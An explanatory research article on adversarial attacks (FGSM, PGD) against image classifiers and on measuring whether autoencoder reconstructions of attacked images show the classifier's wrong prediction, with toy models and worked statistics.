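# Agreement between a classifier's prediction and an autoencoder's reconstruction on adversarial images

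## Adversarial examples and autoencoders

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits. A small, deliberate change to a picture can make the classifier choose the wrong class, even though a person would still choose the right one. In *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020) tested such changes on a network with an added decoder, which turns the network's internal description of a picture back into a picture. When they altered a handwritten 0, the classifier labelled it a 6, and the decoder, working from the same internal description, produced a picture that also looked like a 6.

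Most misclassifications produce only a wrong label, but in this case the autoencoder also produced a reconstruction that matched the wrong label. Two possible inferences from this match depend on how it comes about and how widely it occurs. The first is that the classifier's errors are orderly enough to correct, so that the classifier is robust to attack or could become so. The second is that the internal representation records what people mean by "0" and "6", and not just pixel patterns that happen to go with those labels.

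### Classifiers and attacks

A neural-network classifier takes an image's pixel values, x, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. With two classes and logits of 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The correct label, y, comes from people. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes an image's class as the class "as labeled by a human".

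Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image x to increase the same loss.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reasoned that a tiny change to an image cannot change what it shows, so a good classifier should still give the same prediction. But for every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that altered the prediction. Random noise does far less damage, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they added random noise with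 a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

An attack needs a stated limit, or the attacker could replace the whole picture. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The max norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), so shifting each of them by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the max norm and 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. A budget can therefore be interpreted only if the norm and the pixel scale are known.

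Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a small budget goes so far. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. The largest pixel change stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the effect on the score grows with their number. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

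x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in that direction, in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports that, for a small model trained to tell 3s from 7s, the most damaging perturbation raised the error from 1.6% to 99% but had no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. The decoder's 6 is surprising partly because the attacker need not have drawn a 6 onto the 0.

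A single step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats it with smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step has carried it outside. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow the loss around bends that FGSM would miss. It usually starts from a random point within the budget. Maggipinto and his co-authors took 40 steps of 0.01 with max-norm budgets of up to 0.3 on MNIST. Forty such steps could carry a pixel as far as 0.4, so the projection does real work. (Their written version of the algorithm steps along the gradient itself and not its sign; both variants go by the name PGD.)

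Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which change the image so that the classifier assigns it any class other than the correct one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class t in advance. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of FGSM. The targeted version replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus sign, so that it lowers the loss for t.

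x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

The original attack by Szegedy and his co-authors was also targeted. It searched for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would produce a chosen label, and it made the image network AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

These formulas use only the classifier's loss, so when a decoder attached to the same network draws the wrong digit, that is a side effect of attacking the classifier. An attacker could also include the decoder in the objective, which would be a different and harder test.

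### What robustness means

A model is robust, in the plain sense, if it keeps its correct prediction under every perturbation within a stated budget. "Every" is the demanding word. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in a formula that most later work has adopted. Let S be the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows. Training for robustness then means finding the parameters that solve

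minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents an attacker finding the worst allowed change to each image, while the outer minimum finds network parameters for which even that change does little harm. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so FGSM and PGD are used to approximate it. Adversarial training therefore attacks each training image with PGD, then trains the network on the result with the image's correct label.

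Mądry and his co-authors measured how much adversarial training improves accuracy on perturbed images. An MNIST network with ordinary training classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but 6.4% of images perturbed with FGSM. A network trained adversarially with a perturbation budget of 0.3 reached 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack in their tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network reached 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

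The gap between those last two figures comes from the attack alone, since the network and the budget are the same. Accuracy measured under one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a better attack may cause the model to misclassify more images. FGSM alone is a weak test of a defence. Mądry and his co-authors found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness against PGD.

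Robustness has improved since 2017 but is still far from complete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the max-norm category has a clean accuracy (on unaltered images) of 93.6% and a robust accuracy (under attack) of 75.28% when each pixel can change by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. An attacker can still flip nearly a fifth of the images that the model otherwise gets right. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so robustness also lowers clean accuracy.

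### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. Its first half, the encoder, turns an image x into a list of numbers z, the latent vector. Its second half, the decoder, turns z back into an image x̂, the reconstruction. In the model that produced the 6, the latent vector had 100 numbers and the image had 784 pixels, so the encoder could not copy every pixel into z.

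An autoencoder is trained to reduce its reconstruction error, the distance between its input x and its output x̂. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) gives the usual form, the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels. This error doesn't depend on the correct label. A thin 6 and a bold 6 can be far apart by this measure, so the reconstruction error is poor evidence of which class a reconstruction shows.

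The experiments on agreement mostly use a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number, rather than a single latent vector. These define a distribution, written q(z|x), from which training draws the latent vector at random. The decoder likewise defines a probability distribution over images, p(x|z). The model also has a prior p(z), a fixed bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, which is the distribution assumed for latent vectors before seeing any image.

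The ideal would be to adjust the network until it assigns the highest possible probability to the training images. That calculation would require adding up the contributions of every possible latent vector, which is not feasible. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of that probability. It is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

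The first part is the reconstruction term. E stands for an average over latent vectors drawn from q(z|x). The term is high when the decoder assigns a high likelihood to the original image given those vectors. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared reconstruction error.

The second part subtracts a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalises the encoder for giving an image a spread of latent vectors that differs from the prior. For a single latent number with a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is

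½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A latent variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no KL penalty, because it matches the prior exactly and so carries no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2, while keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. Every detail the encoder records adds to the penalty, so training favors recording only those that reduce the reconstruction loss by more than they add.

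The KL term also makes the latent vectors of different images overlap in the same region, so the decoder learns to produce something image-like across most of that region. If an attack pushes a latent vector away from its usual place, the vector then has a fair chance of still decoding to a recognisable digit. Without the KL term, the encoder could place latent vectors in widely separated clusters, and the decoder would have no training on the space between them.

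However, the ELBO has nothing like the inner maximum of the robust training objective. A variational autoencoder adds randomness at the latent vector, and its input images are ordinary clean ones. The encoder is therefore not trained on worst-case changes to pixels, and there is no reason to expect it to resist them. Szegedy and his co-authors had already tried an early version of the idea, with a classifier on top of a plain autoencoder. The attack still reduced its accuracy to zero, though this took somewhat more distortion, an average of 0.086 compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two ordinary networks with hidden layers.

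### Original, predicted and reconstruction class

An attacked image passed through a classifier and a decoder has three class labels. The original class is the true class of the unaltered image. The predicted class is the one the classifier assigns after the attack. The reconstruction class is the one the decoder's reconstruction appears to show, as judged by a person or another model. In the opening case, these are 0, 6 and 6. Agreement means that the reconstruction class equals the predicted class.

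The decoder's output could have disagreed with the classifier's prediction. If the decoder had produced the correct digit, 0, that would mean the latent vector still held enough information to recover it even though the classifier got it wrong. The decoder could also have produced a different wrong digit, such as a 3, or an unrecognizable smudge.

In *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a related term, calling a classifier "semantically consistent" if its predictions match what the decoder's reconstructions show. In their example from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing and accessories, the reconstruction tended to look like a bag when an attack led the classifier to predict "bag". "Semantic" here refers to the class that a person would see in a picture. The term does not imply that the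 network understands bags, or that any single number in the latent vector represents a handle or a strap.

The original class is the least reliable of the three labels, because it is correct only if the attack has not changed what the image appears to show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this assumption with a small group of people, using CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best adversarially trained network with perturbations of at most 8/255. They estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer matched their original label when judged by people. If an altered image of a horse looks like something else to people, a decoder that draws something else may be reproducing the visible content correctly.

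## How a decoder is connected to a classifier

Whether a reconstruction matches a classifier's wrong prediction depends on what the decoder receives and which parts of the system are trained together. Most experiments connect the decoder to the classifier in one of four ways.

| Arrangement | What the decoder works from | Agreement on an attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The same latent vector as the classifier, with encoder, classifier and decoder trained together | Expected |
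| Class-conditional decoder | A latent vector plus the predicted class, or only the part of the vector reserved for that class | Partly built in |
| Decoder fitted afterwards | The features or logits of a classifier whose weights no longer change | An open question |
| Separate autoencoder | A latent vector from its own encoder, trained without the classifier | Not expected |

The last column assumes that the attack targets only the classifier. Its entries follow from how a small change to the input spreads through the classifier and the decoder.

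### How an attack moves the label and the picture

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of the latent numbers, w·z, and the sign of this sum gives the label. (With ten classes, w is the difference between two classes' weights, and the sign shows which of the two has the higher logit.) An attacker adds a small change δ to x.

The effect of a small change is close to multiplication by a Jacobian, which is a table of rates of change. Each entry in the encoder's Jacobian, J_E, is the change in one latent number per unit of change in one pixel. The decoder's Jacobian, J_D, holds the corresponding rates from latent numbers to output pixels. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature:

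- the latent vector moves by J_E δ
- the classifier's score moves by w·J_E δ
- the reconstruction moves by J_D J_E δ

The attacker chooses δ to push the score past zero, and the same latent movement reaches the decoder. The weights w define one direction in latent space, and movement in that direction may give the decoded image a new shape or barely change it. The prediction and the reconstruction agree only if the movement that changes the score also visibly moves the decoded image towards the predicted class.

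*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) measured how far attacks moved the latent features of a digit classifier whose feature layers also fed a decoder. Averaged over 1,000 MNIST test images, an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3 moved the features by 102.64 in the ℓ2 norm, and a PGD attack moved them by 96.44. Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength moved them by 36.13. PGD is usually the stronger attack, yet it moved the features slightly less than FGSM. This fits the formulas, since the label depends on the movement along w and not on the total distance.

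Agreement can also fail, even after joint training, when the original image lies close to the boundary between two classes. Liu and colleagues point out that such an image can change label when its features have hardly moved. Its reconstruction then stays close to the original picture. Their defence uses this by passing the reconstruction back through the classifier, which works well against weak attacks.

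Real networks are nonlinear, and these movements are too large for a first-order formula to describe accurately. The two toy models below have linear encoders and decoders, so the formulas are exact for them.

### Two toy models

In Model A, an "image" is a pair of numbers (a, b). The first number, a, is the visible class and is either +1 or −1. The second, b, is 0 in all clean data. The model has a single latent number:

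- encoder: z = a + 20b
- label: the sign of z
- decoder: (z, 0)

The model makes no errors on clean data. The input (1, 0) gives z = 1, the label +1 and the reconstruction (1, 0). For the other class, the signs are reversed.

Now the attacker changes b from 0 to −0.06. The latent number becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the label flips to −1. The reconstruction is (−0.2, 0), which is 0.8 from the clean example of the wrong class, (−1, 0), and 1.2 from the clean example of the right class, (1, 0). Judged by the nearer clean example, the reconstruction also shows the wrong class, so it agrees with the label. The reconstruction error is the distance from (1, −0.06) to (−0.2, 0), which is √(1.2² + 0.06²), or about 1.20, compared with zero on clean data.

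Training on clean data would not have prevented this, because b is always 0 in that data and the factor of 20 could be 0 or 1,000 without changing any prediction or reconstruction. The attack also destroys information. The input (−1, 0.04) gives z = −0.2 too, so no method that uses only z can tell which class the input showed.

In Model B, an image is a pair (a, c). Again a = ±1 is the visible class, but c is now a faint mark that always accompanies it: 0.05 when a is +1, and −0.05 when a is −1. The model has two latent numbers:

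- encoder: (z₁, z₂) = (a, 20c)
- label: the sign of 0.1z₁ + z₂
- decoder: (z₁, z₂/20)

The clean input (1, 0.05) gives the latent vector (1, 1), a score of 1.1 and an exact reconstruction. If the attacker changes c from 0.05 to −0.01, the latent vector becomes (1, −0.2). The score is then 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the label flips even though the visible class is still +1. The decoder outputs (1, −0.01), which matches the attacked input, so the reconstruction error is zero.

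The attacker changed one coordinate by −0.06 in both models. In both, the latent vector moved by 1.2 and the score fell by 1.2. The reconstruction moved by 1.2 in Model A but by only 0.06 in Model B, because Model B's decoder shrinks the direction its classifier mostly relies on.

Both models classify clean data perfectly and are, for practical purposes, equally fragile. Model A's label flips once the change exceeds 0.05, and Model B's once it exceeds 0.055. Only Model A shows agreement. A detector based on large reconstruction errors would catch the attack on Model A but miss the one on Model B. However, Model B is easier to repair. Model A needs a new encoder, while Model B's latent vector still contains the correct answer in z₁, so a classifier that used z₁ alone would resist any change to a that is less than 1.

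### Why joint training favours agreement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe a typical jointly trained model. A linear classification layer sits on the latent vector of a variational autoencoder, and training maximises

ELBO(x) + λ · E[ log probability of the correct label ]

where λ, set to 8 in their experiments, controls how much classification counts. Both terms adjust the encoder. It learns to place 6s in a region of latent space where the classification layer outputs "6" and the decoder draws a 6. An attack that moves the latent vector of a 0 into that region should therefore change the label and the picture together.

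The encoder is the likely weak point, because it takes in every pixel. Yang, Xu and colleagues consider the classification layer and the decoder more reliable because they take only the short latent vector as input. If the attack succeeds inside the encoder, both receive the same misleading vector and respond to it as they did in training. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the reconstructions of attacked images did tend to resemble the predicted class.

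A decoder and a classifier can share a latent vector without the reconstruction matching the prediction, as Model B shows. This also happened in the same experiments when Yang, Xu and colleagues replaced the variational autoencoder with a plain one, which has no KL term and no random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the plain autoencoder produced better reconstructions than the variational one, but under attack they had no consistent relation to the predicted labels.

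A variation on Model B shows how random sampling may explain part of the difference. On clean data z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so the decoder can take a from z₁ while the classifier relies on z₂. Suppose training adds independent noise of the same size to each, making each a noisy copy of the same value. The best linear decoder then estimates a from z₁ + z₂, and the best linear classifier also weights them equally. The label and the drawn class now flip together when c falls below −0.05. That takes a change of 0.1 instead of 0.055, so the noise has made the model somewhat more robust. But the encoder still multiplies c by 20, and a change of 0.1 is still small compared with the visible difference between the classes.

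### When the decoder receives the predicted class

A class-conditional reconstruction comes from a decoder that receives a class label or can use only the latent numbers reserved for one class. *A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries* (Yu and Gao, 2021) divides the latent vector into equal blocks, one for each class. The classifier adds up the numbers in each block and predicts the class with the largest total. The model then sets all the blocks except the predicted class's to zero and passes the result to the decoder. Capsule networks, an older design that also represents each class by its own group of numbers, commonly zero out the other classes in the same way.

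During training, the mask keeps only the block of the correct class, so the decoder learns to use the "6" block only for drawing 6s. When an attack changes the predicted label of a 0 to 6, the decoder receives only the "6" block. If it then draws a 6, that is partly because of how it is connected to the classifier. The connection doesn't guarantee a 6, though, because the numbers in that block came from an image of a 0 and may decode to a smudge.

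The mask also switches from one block to another when the latent vector crosses the boundary between classes, so even a tiny crossing can change the reconstruction abruptly. The first-order account cannot describe this effect. In a jointly trained model without a mask, a tiny crossing leaves the reconstruction nearly unchanged.

Experimenters can separate the effect of the mask from the contents of the latent vector by keeping the vector fixed and changing only the label. Yu and Gao decoded attacked digits a second time, using the block for the true class instead of the predicted one, and the output closely matched the input. The latent vector still contained a good description of the original digit, but the mask had kept it from reaching the decoder.

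### When the decoder comes later

A decoder fitted to an already trained classifier cannot change what the classifier's features contain. Because the classifier was trained only to predict labels, its features may retain much of the information the decoder needs to draw the object, or none of it. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) measured this loss in AlexNet by training one set of decoders with AlexNet's weights fixed and another set jointly with AlexNet, as ordinary autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstructed images from the higher layers with much lower error. The difference in error estimates how much image information AlexNet lost because it was not trained to reconstruct images.

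The decoder also adds details from its decoder prior, which is what it tends to draw because of its training, whatever the representation contains. The same 2015 experiments included decoders for hand-designed image descriptions, such as summaries of the edge directions in each part of a picture. These descriptions were computed from greyscale versions of the photographs and held no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly because they had learned what colours such things usually have.

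An attacked image can therefore lead to either result. If its features still describe the shape of a 0, a good decoder may draw a 0 despite the wrong label. If the features are ambiguous but resemble those of a 6, the decoder's prior may fill in the rest of a 6. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks changed the images reconstructed from a standard ImageNet classifier's logits more than those reconstructed from a robust one's.

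The choice of layer also affects the reconstruction. In AlexNet, the reconstruction error roughly doubles between the last convolutional layer, which keeps a map of where features occur, and the next layer, which merges the map into a single list. *FeatInv* (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct images from the features of several frozen classifiers. Reconstructions from pooled features, which average away position, could lose even the content of the image. If a decoder produces the wrong kind of object from a clean image, its output for an attacked one is poor evidence of agreement.

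The classifier can also be added last. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) adds a classifier to the latent space of an already trained generative model and attacks the model through it. The resulting reconstructions were often poorer than those from attacks aimed directly at the latent vector or at the decoder's output, which the paper attributes to the added classifier's inaccuracies. In terms of the first-order account, the direction that changed the classifier's label differed from the one that most clearly changed the picture.

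### Drawing from the prediction alone

In the extreme case, the decoder receives only the classifier's final prediction. This is one form of model inversion, which privacy researchers study because someone who obtains a prediction might recover the private image from it. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) treats the classifier as the encoder, its list of class probabilities as the latent vector, and a second network as the decoder.

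If the decoder receives only the predicted class, written as a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other, it returns the same picture for every image classified as 6. If that picture is a recognisable 6, the reconstruction agrees with the prediction whether or not anyone has attacked the image. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) notes that many different inputs can share one label, so an attacker who has only the label tries to produce a representative image instead of the original.

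Yang, Chang and Liang show that a decoder recovers more individual detail as it receives more of the classifier's prediction. Their classifier recognised 530 people, and they kept the m largest probabilities and set the rest to zero. With m = 2, the list (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). For one photograph taken from the side, the decoder produced a face looking straight ahead when m was 10 or 50, and a face in profile when m was 100. When given only the predicted class, it consistently produced faces seen from the front, although the classifier's training photographs showed people from many angles.

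Such pictures depend heavily on the decoder's prior. The decoder that produced these faces was trained on photographs of other celebrities, none of whom the classifier had been trained to recognise. Current methods make this dependence explicit. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that adjusting pixels directly to maximise a class probability gives unrealistic images. Attackers instead search the latent space of a generator trained on public images for a picture that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. This limits the search to images the generator can produce.

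A classifier's full list of probabilities can hold enough information for a decoder to reconstruct much of the image. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* tested this on AlexNet's last layer, which has one value for each of 1,000 classes, by giving a decoder the full list, then only the five largest values, and then everything except those five. Reconstruction quality depended little on the top predictions. Most of the image information lay in the small values for the other classes, which were enough to show whether an apple was red or had been recoloured green or blue. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) also recovered rich detail from AlexNet's class probabilities, using a decoder designed to avoid the blur that comes from averaging all the possible images. An attack that raises one wrong class to the top could therefore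 leave enough information in the other 999 values for a decoder to reconstruct the original object.

A decoder can reconstruct images poorly even when the classifier's predictions contain the necessary detail. With a frozen face classifier, the first decoder that Yang, Chang and Liang trained for this comparison had an average reconstruction loss of 0.1072. Training the classifier and decoder together cut the loss to 0.0085 but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. A decoder trained on additional faces reached a loss of 0.0083 without any change to the original classifier or its accuracy.

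### When the autoencoder is separate

A separate autoencoder has its own encoder, and so its own Jacobian. The attacker computes δ from the classifier's gradients, so there is no reason to expect δ to move the autoencoder's latent vector much further than random noise of the same size would. The reconstruction should therefore still show the original class. Some attacks transfer between networks, so agreement with the classifier's prediction is possible, but using a separate autoencoder does not make it more likely.

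This expected disagreement makes separate autoencoders useful for purification, which changes a possibly attacked input before classification to undo the attack. *PuVAE* (2019) uses a variational autoencoder to clean images before they reach a target classifier. Defense-GAN, as described in *PurSAMERE* (2026), replaces the input with the closest image that a separately trained generator can produce. In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared statistics of normal and attacked images and concluded that their autoencoder pulls attacked images back towards normal ones.

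Keeping the autoencoder separate from the classifier can make attacks harder to detect. MagNet, an earlier defence, flags images that a separate autoencoder reconstructs badly. Liu and colleagues argue that an autoencoder that shares the classifier's feature layers detects attacks better, because an attack on the classifier then also disturbs the reconstruction.

The prediction for separate autoencoders also assumes that the attacker ignores them. A defence-aware attack can choose δ to target both the classifier and the defence. *PurSAMERE* cites earlier tests in which strong defence-aware attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of purification methods that rely on randomness.

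Some systems do not fit neatly into one of these arrangements. Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, part of a software library for detecting unusual inputs, places an autoencoder in front of a frozen classifier, but trains the autoencoder by comparing the classifier's predictions for the original image and its reconstruction. By default, the training loss gives zero weight to the difference between the images themselves. The reconstruction therefore need not look like the input, and there is little basis for predicting which class a person would see in it.

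## How agreement is measured

Maggipinto and colleagues noticed agreement by looking at decoded images. This can show that agreement happens, but comparing two models, or one model before and after adversarial training, requires a numerical score. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), an early study of attacks that make an autoencoder output a chosen image, notes that reconstruction has no clear-cut criterion of success. Agreement is easier to score than reconstruction because the only judgment needed is which class the reconstructed image shows.

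### The agreement rate

An attack succeeds if the model classified the unaltered image correctly and assigns a different class to the altered one. The agreement rate is the share of successful attacks in which the decoder draws the class that the classifier predicts:

agreement rate = (successful attacks where reconstruction class = predicted class) ÷ (all successful attacks)

A study should also report the share of reconstructions that show the original class and the share that show neither class. Two models could both have an agreement rate of 40%, while the other 60% of reconstructions show the original class in one model and smudges in the other. In *DARCCC* (2018), which tested capsule networks, reconstructions of images attacked with FGSM were smudges that resembled neither the predicted class nor the original one.

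The agreement rate must exclude failed attacks. When an attack fails, the predicted class is still the original class, so any faithful reconstruction matches the prediction. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed and 620 show agreement, while another 1,000 fail and 970 produce faithful reconstructions. Pooling them gives (620 + 970) ÷ 2,000, or 79.5%, instead of 62%. The pooled rate would also rise as the model became more robust, even if the rate for successful attacks stayed the same.

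If failed attacks are left out, the agreement rate covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, and these are not a random sample. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) attacked their capsule networks with targeted PGD and succeeded on 96.0% of house-number images but only 49.3% of CIFAR-10 images. An agreement rate for the CIFAR-10 network would therefore describe about half the images, probably those whose classification was easiest to change. Studies should report the attack's success rate alongside the agreement rate, and a comparison between two models should use only images on which the attack succeeded against both.

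### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter has 1,000 successful attacks on a digit classifier, and a judge names the digit in each reconstruction.

| Reconstruction shows | Count | Observed share | Share after correcting for the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class | 620 | 62% | 65% |
| The original class | 250 | 25% | 26% |
| Another class | 130 | 13% | 9% |

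The 95% interval for the agreement rate comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000) = 0.62 ± 0.03

The interval runs from about 59% to 65%. With only 100 attacks, it would run from about 52% to 72%. It reflects only the chance variation in which images were tested. Retraining the same model from a different random start could change the rate by more than this, so careful researchers train several copies and report how much the results differ. The formula also requires independent images, so ten attacks on the same photograph do not count as ten images.

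The last column allows for the judge's mistakes. To estimate them, the experimenter has the judge label reconstructions of clean, correctly classified images, which ought to show the original class. Suppose the judge gets 5% of these wrong and the errors fall evenly on the nine other digits. If the true agreement rate is a, the judge will report

observed rate = 0.95a + (0.05 ÷ 9)(1 − a)

The first term counts matches that the judge labels correctly, and the second counts other pictures that it mislabels as the predicted digit. An observed rate of 0.62 gives a = 0.65, with an interval of about 0.62 to 0.68. The same formula gives the corrected share for the original class. In this example, the judge's errors had moved some true matches into the "another class" row.

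Real errors are not evenly spread, since people and classifiers confuse 4 with 9 more often than 4 with 0. A fuller correction therefore uses a table of how often the judge gives each answer for each true digit. But that table comes from clean reconstructions, and attacked images may produce blurrier ones, so the judge may make more mistakes than the correction accounts for.

The correction stops being useful when the classifier that labels the reconstructions is unreliable. Qin and colleagues found that, without special training, a capsule network gave different labels to the original and its own reconstruction for 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images. With a classifier that unreliable, the corrected rate would depend heavily on how the errors were distributed.

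### Choosing the judge

Yang and colleagues express perfect semantic consistency as an equation that holds for every latent vector z:

classifier's label for z = human-level label for the decoder's picture of z

The human-level label comes from an imaginary classifier that is as robust as human vision. Yang and colleagues note that no such classifier is available, and they train their model without one. An agreement rate uses an actual judge instead to estimate how often the equation holds for the latent vectors that attacks produce.

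People are the closest substitute, provided they do not know the original or predicted class. Someone who knows the classifier predicted "6" is more likely to see a 6 in an ambiguous loop. The human study by Qin and colleagues is a good model for the procedure, although its participants labelled attacked inputs rather than reconstructions. Participants saw one image at a time, from a mixture of clean and attacked images, and did not know the purpose of the study. Five people labelled each image.

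That study counted only images that all five people labelled the same way. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it would distort an agreement rate because people disagree most about smudges. Excluding the 130 reconstructions in the last row of the invented example for lack of a unanimous label would have raised the agreement rate from 62% to 71%. It is better to let people answer "no recognisable digit" and keep those answers in the total.

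A separately trained classifier can judge many more images than people can, but an attack on one network sometimes fools another. Qin and colleagues computed attacks on a substitute network with the same design as their target and then tried them on the target. On images of house numbers, 28.7% of the PGD attacks transferred, compared with 1.7% of the attacks made with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a change that is small in the ℓ2 norm.

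A decoder can copy the attacker's perturbation into its reconstruction. If the perturbation transfers to the judge, the judge will assign the reconstruction to the predicted class even when people would assign it to the original class, and the agreement rate will be too high. The experimenter can check for this by showing the judge the attacked inputs. A judge that assigns many of them to the predicted class when people don't is unsuitable. A judge with a different architecture, or one trained on adversarial examples, is less likely to have this problem, and people can check a sample of its answers.

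The most convenient way to classify each reconstruction is with the attacked classifier itself. *Adversarial examples for generative models* did this by feeding each reconstruction back through the same encoder and classifier. This is circular because the attacker designed the perturbation to fool that encoder and classifier, and any of it that survives in the reconstruction can fool them again.

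Using the attacked classifier to label the reconstruction can give a false agreement, as it does for toy Model B from the previous section. Model B's reconstruction, (1, −0.01), still showed the original class, but passing it back through Model B's encoder gives a score of −0.1 and the wrong label again. The prediction and the reconstruction would therefore be counted as agreeing even though they show different classes.

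The problem is worse if training already rewards agreement. Qin and colleagues added a loss that trains their network to give a reconstruction the same class as the input. If such a network classified its own reconstructions, the measured agreement would partly reflect how well that training had worked.

### Why similarity scores measure something else

Many studies of reconstructions report a similarity score in place of a class. The simplest is the reconstruction error of the attacked input x′, measured in pixels. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the features they produce, so that small shifts and changes of texture count for less than they do in pixels. Cosine similarity in a reference encoder also compares features. If φ is the encoder, the score is

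φ(x′)·φ(x̂) ÷ ( ‖φ(x′)‖ ‖φ(x̂)‖ )

which equals 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction.

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores as ways to detect backdoors in image encoders. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training, so that the encoder gives any image with a certain trigger a representation close to that of a chosen class. The defence reconstructs an image from its representation with a diffusion model and flags the image if the reconstruction does not resemble it. The paper measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random clean image above a random backdoored one, where 0.5 is chance. Across three attacks, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.74 for pixel distance and 0.90 to 0.997 for cosine similarity in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels.

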